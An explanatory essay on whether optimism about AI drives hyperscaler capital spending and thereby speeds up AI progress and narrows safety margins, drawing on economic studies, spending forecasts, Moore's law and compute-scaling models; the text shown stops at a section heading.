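# Self-fulfilling optimism in AI capital spending and its effect on safety margins

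## How a forecast about AI can help bring itself about

Self-fulfilling optimism in AI investment is the idea that expectations of rapid AI progress help cause that progress. Executives who expect AI systems to improve quickly order chips and data centers. Researchers then use the added compute (the computing power that trains AI models, runs experiments and serves customers) to build better systems, which seem to confirm the executives' expectations. Spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers is called capital expenditure, or capex. The largest spenders are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Their customers include frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable models.

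If optimism brings powerful AI systems forward by some years, researchers have less time to work out how to control them. If the optimism collapses, they might regain some of that time.

### Self-fulfilling and merely correct forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of how a prediction can make itself true in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He described a bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumor spreads that it cannot pay. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and lends out the rest for long periods, so it cannot repay everyone at once even when its loans are good. Depositors who believe the rumor rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails, which makes the initially false rumor true. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.

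A self-fulfilling expectation is a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true, when the outcome would otherwise have come later or not at all. This last condition is the hard part to check, because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had held the belief. The record shows only that someone predicted an outcome and it happened, which is also true of a forecast that was merely correct.

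Optimism about AI is probably self-fulfilling only to a degree. If a capability arrives in 2028 during a boom but would have arrived in 2031 without one, optimism brought it forward by three years. In a bank run, depositors can make a bank fail simply by withdrawing their money, but investors' shared optimism about AI cannot guarantee that the compute they fund will produce better models.

### From belief to data center and back

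The loop begins with the belief that more compute will keep improving AI models. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as "betting that computing power will remain important". An executive who shares that belief orders chips and signs contracts for buildings and electricity.

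Machines commonly take one to two years to go from order to operation, and they can take longer. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated in July 2026 that a data center takes three years to build, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*, a Chinese news item on the bank's research. Money alone does not remove the delay. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

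Once the machines are running, a lab can train larger models and run more experiments at once. If a shortage of compute was holding researchers back, better models follow. Executives see those models, raise their expectations and order more machines. The loop can also run downward, with a disappointing model leading to smaller orders and slower progress.

Because of the delay between ordering machines and seeing results, the models that impress executives today ran on machines that companies ordered a year or more ago, when budgets were much smaller. The results of today's orders will appear in 2028 or 2029. By then the companies will have placed two or three more years of orders, so a boom can continue for years before anyone learns whether its largest purchases made sense.

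### Three tests

Nobody can observe what would have happened if people had not believed the forecast, so the case that it helped bring itself about depends on indirect evidence. That evidence can help answer three narrower questions that make up the claim.

- The investment test: did the belief raise investment beyond what current demand justified? A company that adds servers because customers are already waiting for them is following demand, whatever its executives think about the future.
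- The capability test: did the investment change what AI can do? Money can also go into higher prices for the same chips, into idle machines, or into serving existing models to more people.
- The timing test: would the result have come as soon without the belief? Researchers also find better algorithms, and a more cautious industry would still have built data centers, perhaps later.

Optimism fulfills itself only if it raised investment, the investment raised capabilities, and those capabilities would otherwise have come later.

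The investment test at first seems to count against the claim. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In January, three Bank of Italy economists had reached a compatible result. They calculated that services from new data centers could soon add about as much to US output as the investment itself, if data centers stayed as busy and prices as high as they were then (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*).

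But some of the customers are also acting on a belief. *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, an article by 赵 on research by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $1.69 trillion of cloud orders on their books in mid-2026. A considerable share came from a few AI labs that can pay only while investors keep funding them. A lab's order looks like current demand in a cloud company's accounts, but it may depend on the same optimism, held by the lab's investors. Full data centers therefore do not settle the investment test. Separate evidence is needed to show what spending reveals about the executives' own beliefs.

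### The technical forecast and the financial forecast

Optimism about AI combines a technical forecast that AI will become much more capable with a financial forecast that it will earn enough to pay for the build-out.

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on a data center whose equipment lasts five years. It expects models trained there to do a week of a software engineer's work unaided, and it expects the center to earn $150 billion after running costs. The models arrive on schedule and do the work. But two competitors match them within months, all three companies cut prices, and the center earns only $70 billion after running costs over its life. The company loses $30 billion even though its technical forecast was right. Conversely, modest models that sell widely could earn back the cost of a data center.

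赵 reports that Goldman Sachs puts the 2026 and 2027 capex of six companies at about $1.73 trillion. The bank estimates that they would need about $1.42 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15 percent annual return on that spending. Covering running costs and the wear on the equipment would take about $920 billion, or a little over $300 billion a year. 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) summarizes another Goldman note with a similar break-even figure of about $300 billion a year. The $1.42 trillion estimate assumes that chips stay useful for five years. If they last only three, the companies must replace them sooner and will need considerably more revenue. Faster technical progress could shorten the chips' useful life by making older ones obsolete, which would make the revenue target harder to hit.

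The two forecasts also persuade different people. An executive may order a data center because of what the models are expected to do, while a lender mainly wants to know whether the loan will be repaid. Lenders now matter more because the companies have less cash of their own. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) projects negative free cash flow at all six of the largest hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. The loop therefore depends more on outsiders' belief in the financial forecast, and it could stop if they lose that belief, even while the models keep improving.

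### Moore's law

Moore's law is the usual example of a technical forecast that helped to produce its own result. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. He projected that the number would keep doubling for ten more years, to about 65,000 in 1975. That year Moore, by then at Intel, attributed the growth to larger chips, finer features, and designs that wasted less of the surface. Little wasted surface remained, so he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, starting around 1980.

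Keeping to the pace of Moore's law was partly a problem of coordination. A factory for a new generation of chips needs new machines for printing circuits, new chemicals and new test equipment, all at about the same time. If one supplier is two years late, it holds up everybody else, and a supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. In the early 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began to publish a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and continued until 2016. It listed what chipmakers would need each year and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers could see what to work on and when buyers would want it. Moore remarked in the 1990s that the law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

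Skeptics reply that the doubling was due mostly to physics and demand. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that a smaller transistor, run at a proportionally lower voltage, switches faster and uses less power, so shrinking transistors improved chips in almost every respect. Buyers of computers and later of phones paid for each new factory. The doubling had also gone on for more than 25 years before the industry had a common roadmap. Once physical limits set in, agreeing on a roadmap did not help. Roadmaps from the early 2000s projected processors running at more than ten gigahertz by about 2010, but engineers could not lower voltages much further after about 2005, and ordinary processors stalled near four gigahertz.

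The skeptics are probably right about why transistors could shrink at all. The shared expectation explains only why companies shrank them at such a regular pace and kept paying as the work got harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. No one knows how much slower the industry would have moved without the forecast, because there is no second chip industry for comparison, so the timing test remains unresolved even for the best-known case.

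AI has no common roadmap, although the hyperscalers' published spending plans and long contracts give makers of memory, chips and power equipment some of the guidance that one would provide. Forecasts of AI progress also have a less secure physical basis than chip forecasts did, because chipmakers could use Dennard's rules to predict how a smaller transistor would perform, while AI developers rely on an observed trend. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically.

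### How much the companies are spending

The five largest US spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, together spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the total at $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts available by June 2026 added up to about $755 billion for that year. These totals cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, but leave out Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller cloud providers, which spent about $38 billion in 2025.

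The latest quarterly reports raise the 2026 figure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion from July to September, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to Fitzgerald. With the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter give for Oracle, the total for the five companies is roughly $785–805 billion, a little over twice the 2025 total and about five times the 2022 total. The earlier figure of $755 billion was already equal to 2.4 percent of US GDP, against about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is rough, because the companies also build abroad.

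The companies have not yet given spending totals for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Outside forecasters do give totals, and the broadest come from the research firm TrendForce, in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and from Morgan Stanley, in Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*.

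| Forecast for 2027 | Companies counted | Capex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and Wachter, June 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | $1.09 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, July 2026, in 钛媒体 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX | about $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings, August 2026 | Those five and Oracle | over $1.3 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026, in 东方财富网 | Five US hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion |
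| TrendForce, October 2026, in Telecompaper | Five US and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, November 2026, in Insider Monkey | Eight companies | $1.64 trillion |

Much of the spread between forecasts comes from how many companies each forecaster counts. For five US companies, the range is only about $1.1–1.2 trillion. Wall Street's consensus for 2027 was about $920 billion in June, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. By September it had risen to $1.1 trillion. Morgan Stanley kept its overall forecast in November after share prices fell.

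Budgets are rising partly because the same equipment has become more expensive, and not only because companies are more optimistic. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecasts in July, it pointed to a 20 percent increase in the cost of AI chips as well as to slower construction. Memory prices have risen far more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 270 percent during 2026, and that memory would make up 47 percent of cloud companies' capex that year and 68 percent in 2027. The 68 percent figure is hard to accept, because Alphabet put about 35 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter into data centers, as opposed to servers and networking equipment. If other companies divide their spending in a similar way, memory and data centers would leave nothing for processors.

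Capital spending could still plausibly grow faster than the compute it buys. TrendForce expected the supply of server memory, measured in bits, to grow by 27 percent in 2027 while spending grew by 50 percent. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) reports that worldwide spending on servers rose 52 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of servers rose only 15.4 percent. Server counts miss part of the growth, since a new AI server does far more computing than an older machine. Electric power is a better physical measure, and Morgan Stanley expected computing capacity measured this way to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to about 120 in 2028, or nearly 60 percent a year. The capability test depends on the added compute, which need not double when capex doubles.

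### The safety margin

The safety margin is the time, resources and freedom to delay available for safety work before AI reaches a given level of capability. Safety work includes research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and protection against theft and misuse.

Time is the number of months until the capability arrives. Resources are the researchers, money and compute that safety teams can use in that time. Freedom to delay is a company's practical ability to hold a model back when tests reveal a problem. A team with three years and no compute may achieve less than a team with one year and plenty of compute, and neither achieves much if the company releases the model regardless.

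A spending boom can affect the time, the resources and the freedom to delay that make up a safety margin in different ways. If the loop works, it shortens the time available. It may add resources, since safety researchers also need compute for their experiments and a richer company can hire more of them. It probably reduces the freedom to delay, because much of the money is promised for future years. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin, Fitzgerald reports. A frontier lab takes on a similar obligation when it signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity over future years, often before anyone has built it. The lab must make those payments whether or not it has a model it considers safe to sell.

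## Testing whether executives' beliefs move investment

Executives often have good reasons to become more optimistic about AI. Customers ask for more computing power than a company can supply, or a new model succeeds at work that the previous one could not do. The same news would justify buying more machines, so optimism and spending would rise together even if optimism had no effect on spending. Economists call this an identification problem, because researchers cannot tell from the correlation alone whether optimism raised spending or the news raised both.

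An experiment could separate the effect of executives' beliefs from that of customer demand. Researchers would show a more hopeful forecast to a randomly chosen half of a group of executives and compare what the two halves spent. Because chance decided who saw the forecast, customer demand would be about the same in both halves, and any difference in spending would come from belief. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele studied an experiment of this kind among Italian companies in 2020, though it concerned inflation. Some companies, chosen at random, regularly received the latest inflation figures. Higher expected inflation led companies to raise prices, borrow more, and cut jobs and capital. So beliefs can change investment, but only a handful of people decide most AI capex, which is too few for a random trial.

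Without an experiment, the best evidence is optimism that demand cannot explain. If executives make forecasting errors that an outsider could have predicted from public figures, part of their optimism did not come from knowing their customers better. Comparing spending at companies with the same beliefs but different orders, or the same orders but different beliefs, also helps.

### What finance chiefs expected and what they spent

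Duke University has surveyed chief financial officers (CFOs) of US companies every quarter since 1996, asking, among other things, how much they expect their company's earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. In *Expectations and Investment* (2016), Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer compared the answers with what companies later spent. When CFOs as a group expected earnings to grow one percentage point faster, they planned about 0.6 points more growth in capital spending, and actual business investment also grew about 0.6 points faster over the following year.

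Executives' expectations helped explain their investment plans in ways that stock market values did not. Economists have traditionally explained investment with Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is high, a company can create value by buying more equipment. Controlling for q hardly changed the link between expectations and investment plans.

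The link weakened considerably when Gennaioli and colleagues controlled for other market measures. With the past year's stock returns included, an extra point of expected earnings growth went with only 0.28 points of actual investment growth. Controlling for changes in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, reduced this to 0.26. Shareholders and lenders had apparently reacted to much of the same news as the finance chiefs, as one would expect if good news drives both optimism and spending. Expectations also explained much less about individual companies than about the whole economy. They accounted for roughly 10 percent of the variation in a company's plans over time and 4 percent of the variation in its actual spending.

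Causation could also run the other way, since a finance chief who plans to expand may expect higher earnings as a result. Gennaioli and colleagues think this unlikely, because a year's purchases add little to a company's existing capital and take time to produce anything. They also found that companies invest more when their finance chiefs are more optimistic about the US economy, which one company's plans can hardly change. This addresses reverse causation but not the common cause, because a strong economy also brings in customers, which could itself raise investment.

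The finance chiefs' forecasting errors are more revealing because they were predictable from past profits, which anyone could have looked up. Earnings growth tended to fall short of their forecasts after profitable years and to beat them after poor ones. When the past year's earnings were one percentage point higher relative to assets, the next year's earnings growth came in about nine points lower relative to the forecast. The finance chiefs seem to have assumed that good times would continue, so part of their optimism had little to do with future demand.

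Gennaioli and colleagues measured the effect of expectations as a whole and did not isolate changes in belief that observable conditions do not explain. Misplaced optimism probably still led to some of the investment. Companies are unlikely to have acted only on the well-founded part of their forecasts, since a finance chief who knew which part was mistaken would have corrected it.

Evidence from elsewhere fits this reading. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, in *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, found that stock analysts' optimism about long-term earnings is associated with an investment boom, followed one to two years later by disappointing earnings and a contraction. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found similar cycles in shipping, where owners also order expensive equipment well before they can use it. John Graham, who helps run the Duke survey, similarly holds in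 *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) that finance chiefs' expectations can be biased and still correlate with important corporate decisions.

This evidence makes it plausible that beliefs move AI investment too, but it is indirect. The company-level survey answers that Gennaioli and colleagues used end in 2012 and concern earnings over the next 12 months, while a data center ordered today has to bring in revenue from about 2028 onward. Executives have less information about that period, which leaves more room for both optimism and error.

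### Looking for the same link in AI spending

The closest AI counterpart uses earnings calls, on which executives present quarterly results to investors and answer questions. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, collected every sentence about AI in the calls of US public companies. They scored each call by counting the positive words in those sentences, subtracting the negative ones, and dividing by the number of sentences in the call. A company counted as AI-positive in a quarter if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average since 2012. The share of such companies rose from almost none in 2016 to nearly 25 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

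In the first three quarters of 2025, capital spending by AI-positive companies grew roughly 25 percentage points faster than spending by the rest. Since early 2024, the AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in capital spending by US public companies, while spending at the others shrank slightly. But in 2023, the AI-positive companies' investment had grown more slowly. They may have needed time to turn their optimism into orders, or they may have waited for customers.

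Most of the optimists did not increase their spending much. AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to investment growth in 2025, but the largest 1 percent of companies by assets supplied 10 of those points, mostly from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Kalyani and Li conclude that these companies were responding to current and expected demand, much of it from the smaller optimists, who rent computing power instead of building it. The study shows that optimism and investment went together in the largest companies, but it does not separate the effect of optimism from the effect of demand.

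Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found no significant link between a company's use of AI and its capex. They used a language model to score how deeply each of 510 large companies had built AI into its business, based on annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Using AI is different from being optimistic about it, but the study helps explain the earlier result. Kalyani and Li added up dollars, so a few giants dominated their totals. Yu and colleagues compared companies with one another, and fewer than six of the 510 were responsible for the surge in technology spending. Statistically, then, the AI boom consists of about five companies over two or three years. They all became more optimistic and busier at the same time, and no method can show much with so few cases.

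Researchers have also asked language models to read an earnings call and predict the company's later capex. A further weakness of this approach is that the model may have seen the outcome in its training data. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave a model only a company's name and a date and asked whether the company's capex had gone up or down. For Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, the model assigned a 97 percent probability to "up", which was correct. Across many companies, predictions from earnings calls were more accurate where the model showed more of this recall. The extra accuracy disappeared for quarters after the model's training data ended. Kalyani and Li avoided the problem by counting words from a fixed list.

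### Working back from spending to belief

Wachter and Wachter instead infer executives' beliefs from their companies' spending. If companies buy equipment only while they expect the next dollar to earn an adequate return, unusually large purchases mean that they consider the equipment unusually productive.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output Y depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

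Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. A company in the AI sector stops buying capital when the next dollar would no longer earn the 15 percent a year that investors require plus 25 percent for wear and obsolescence. In this model, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to productivity.

In 2022, before the boom, the five largest spenders invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that the sector was then in a steady state, in which capital stays constant because spending only replaces what wears out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies had 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, of which $1,090 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027.

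Let m be the factor by which productivity rose. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old equipment and expand the total from $620 billion to m times $620 billion. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger total. This gives

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

and therefore m ≈ 2.7. In other words, managers are spending as if the AI sector had already become 2.7 times as productive before 2024. The figure does not depend on the 15 percent return, as long as that stays the same throughout. Nor is it very sensitive to the 2027 estimate, because spending of $1.2 trillion that year would raise it only to about 2.8. If equipment loses 15 percent of its value each year instead of 25 percent, the factor falls to 2.2.

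Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size after 2027, with a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030. The three resulting scenarios start from an AI sector that made up about 3 percent of output before the boom.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | GDP added by AI by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
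| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The spending data imply only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table do not reveal what executives believe. In the moderate scenario, managers are right about the first jump, yet yearly investment settles well below the roughly $755 billion forecast for 2026. Once the companies have caught up with the new productivity, they mainly need to replace old equipment.

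Expectations alone can raise investment in this model. When the chance of another jump in 2028 goes from zero to 50 percent, the capital companies want rises from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, before productivity has changed. This result follows from how the model works and is not a finding about real companies. It also makes the 2.7 figure less certain, because Wachter and Wachter assume that companies gave no weight to further jumps before 2028, an assumption they admit is unrealistic. By their formula, companies would want just as much capital after a past jump of only about 1.5 times if they also expected an even chance of another 2.7-fold jump the next year.

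The inference also requires that companies, taken together, maximize their value, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they may not. Managers can be collectively overoptimistic, as they were when telecommunications companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies in a race may each build for a market share that they cannot all win. Cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, could instead invest too little, and the calculation would then understate what they believe.

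To see how much a race might matter, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factors were 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. The factor partly reflects how much each company was already spending. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, while Amazon spent $64 billion, including on warehouses, so Oracle's executives are probably not three times as optimistic about AI as Amazon's.

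The method cannot show that the beliefs are correct, because its only inputs are spending and how fast equipment wears out. It would give a factor of 2.7 even if productivity had not risen. Wachter and Wachter describe the boom as "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". The method also cannot test whether beliefs move investment, because a company with real customers and one with imaginary customers would buy the same machines and get the same factor.

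### Why equally optimistic companies build different amounts

How much a company builds depends on its forecast and also on what a mistake would cost. Suppose it must choose its capacity before it knows demand. Let Cu be the cost of building one unit too few, mainly lost profit, and Co the cost of building one unit too many. Let F be the chance that demand turns out lower than capacity. The last unit built then stands idle with probability F, at a cost of Co, and prevents a loss of Cu with probability 1 − F. It is worth adding units until the two sides balance:

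F × Co = (1 − F) × Cu, so F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Two hypothetical companies both expect demand for between 10 and 30 data centers, with every value equally likely. For the first, a missing data center costs three times as much as an idle one. To minimize its expected costs, it builds enough to have a 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent, chance of meeting demand, which is 25 data centers. For the second, the costs are reversed, so it accepts a 25 percent chance and builds 15. An observer who looked only at spending would see the first company build two-thirds more and wrongly conclude that it was more optimistic, even though their forecasts are identical.

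The heads of Alphabet and Meta have described their companies as being in much the same position as the company that builds 25. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, and that Alphabet could find other uses for spare infrastructure. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but building too slowly was the greater risk. Both companies have large advertising profits to absorb a loss. They can also use spare servers for search, video or ads, or order less the next year and grow into what they have. This keeps Co low. Cu is high if, as both men evidently believe, a company that falls behind in AI may not catch up.

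Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is at least as confident about the technology, but he was buying less compute than that confidence seemed to imply. He explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei gave a 90 percent chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take only one or two. He was much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He thought it might take another one or two years, and could imagine it taking five, though he doubted it would.

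Anthropic must reserve data centers a year or two ahead. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If it grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $50 billion and then $250 billion. If Anthropic had contracted for $1 trillion of compute a year, $250 billion would cover only a quarter of the annual bill, and Amodei assumed that the commitment would run for five years. He said that even revenue of $800 billion would leave the company bankrupt.

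The capacity rule shows that the risk of ruin holds Anthropic back. In Amodei's simplified example, $50 billion of compute for serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so each missing dollar of compute loses $2 of profit, while each idle dollar wastes $1. The ratio is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 percent, which would favor building generously. But the rule assumes that every idle unit costs the same, and for a young company the last few contracts may bring bankruptcy. If that risk makes each idle dollar as bad as losing $8, the ratio falls to 2 / (2 + 8), or 20 percent. Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", though not for a full tenfold increase.

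Patel objected that a true country of geniuses would be worth almost any amount of compute. He argued that the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research if other companies were slow to hire them. Amodei replied that research brings diminishing returns as spending grows, and doubted that $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor were spending the trillion, and Amodei said that competitor might go bankrupt first.

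The industry's total spending can grow quickly even if each company limits its own. Amodei estimated that AI companies were adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that the amount was tripling each year. At that pace the industry would spend several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

A mistaken financial forecast could still speed up the technology. Amodei also pointed out in the interview that a lab that overestimates demand has more compute left for research, so it loses money but trains stronger models. Alphabet and Meta could use spare machines in the same way. The research gains offset part of the loss from overbuilding for any company rich enough to survive it.

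### Customers already waiting

The rival explanation is that companies are building what customers have ordered. According to Wachter and Wachter, in the spring of 2026 Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted work it had yet to deliver, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Oracle had $553 billion, more than four times its total a year earlier, and Google Cloud had $460 billion. Microsoft was still short of capacity in October.

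Orders like these can raise investment without making anybody more optimistic. Under the capacity rule, a signed contract makes low demand less likely, so a company builds more even if its expectations for the rest of the market stay the same. Some contracts also move the risk to the customer. Oracle reported that for most of the equipment in its recent large AI contracts, customers either pay in advance or supply the chips themselves, so Oracle needs little confidence in AI to accept these contracts.

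The backlog is still weaker evidence than its size suggests. Microsoft's figure includes commercial contracts for ordinary software, and a good part of the cloud companies' orders comes from AI labs funded by investors. Wachter and Wachter expect the orders Amazon builds for in 2027 to include two gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and up to five for Anthropic, so even Amodei's cautious purchases are part of the demand that the cloud companies report. Alphabet had also promised more than $70 billion in guarantees and similar support for infrastructure that other companies are building. A company that was only filling orders would have less reason to take that risk.

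Meta did not have a large cloud business in 2025, so it had no backlog of orders comparable to Alphabet's. Its capex nevertheless rose from $39 billion in 2024 to a forecast $135 billion in 2026, or about 3.5 times, while Alphabet's rose from $53 billion to a forecast $180 billion, or 3.4 times. If cloud orders were the main cause, Alphabet's spending should have grown much faster. Meta does have its own demand for AI, which helps it choose which ads and posts to show, and in April it attributed part of a budget increase to higher component prices. But its spending grew as fast as that of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of orders, which suggests that its executives' expectations drove much of the increase.

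Demand probably explains why existing data centers are full and why cloud companies can borrow to build more. Belief probably matters more for machines that will start work in 2028, because even a company with a long list of orders has to guess how many of those customers will still be able to pay. Executives' beliefs therefore very likely raised AI spending, but nobody has measured how much of the total comes from belief and how much from demand.

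### Public statements are also sales pitches

Pichai and Zuckerberg spoke when investors were worried about the cost of AI. An executive who has already decided to spend heavily has an incentive to call caution dangerous. Confident forecasts also attract engineers who want to work on something important, and a promise to build on an enormous scale may discourage rivals from competing. Amodei had an interest in sounding cautious, since customers and lenders prefer a company that looks prudent. In the same interview, he said he had the impression that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet".

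The incentive to exaggerate affects the AI studies more than the older survey. Finance chiefs can answer the Duke survey anonymously, so they gain little by exaggerating. On an earnings call, executives are speaking to the people whose money the company wants. Kalyani and Li's measure of optimism therefore includes some salesmanship that they cannot remove.

The salesmanship may itself affect investment. Potì (2026), in *Narrative Forecasts*, found that when managers sound more positive on earnings calls, analysts tend to revise their forecasts, and these revisions lead to systematic errors. The link was stronger for prepared presentations than for answers to questions. If such forecasts make shares more valuable and loans cheaper, an executive with private doubts can still help to pay for a data center by sounding optimistic, and the investors' beliefs, rather than the executive's, would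 drive the investment.

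## Estimating how much AI progress the extra spending buys

Extra spending on data centers speeds up AI progress only if researchers can use the machines to make better models. A lab can put the extra compute into a larger training run, which produces a more capable model directly. It can also run more small-scale experiments to test new training methods or data mixes, and keep what works. These experiments lead to better algorithms, so the next training run can produce a more capable model on the same machines.

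The final training runs that produce released models account for a small part of AI labs' spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the share at 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese labs. Much of the rest pays for experiments.

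### From compute to time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and then gives the tasks to the model. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

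From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute labs used for research also grew at a steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that the growth in compute drove the growth in time horizon. If this is right, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizon.

Their derivation starts with the time horizon Y as a function of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

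Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice as much compute. The product A × C is the effective compute. Algorithms improve at a speed that depends on experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles down. Whenever E^λ pulls ahead, algorithms improve faster until A^β catches up. In the long run the two grow together, so

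growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this takes only months at recent growth rates. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so quadrupling compute in a year is twice the growth rate of doubling it.

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

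growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since Y and compute both grew at constant rates for years, the factor in front of g must have been constant too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the factor about 0.9. The time horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as compute, and at OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same pace.

However, two steady trends don't establish that one caused the other, because the number of researchers and much else in the industry also grew steadily. The causal claim comes from the second equation, in which experimental compute is the only input that improves algorithms.

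### Testing the rule on Llama and Qwen

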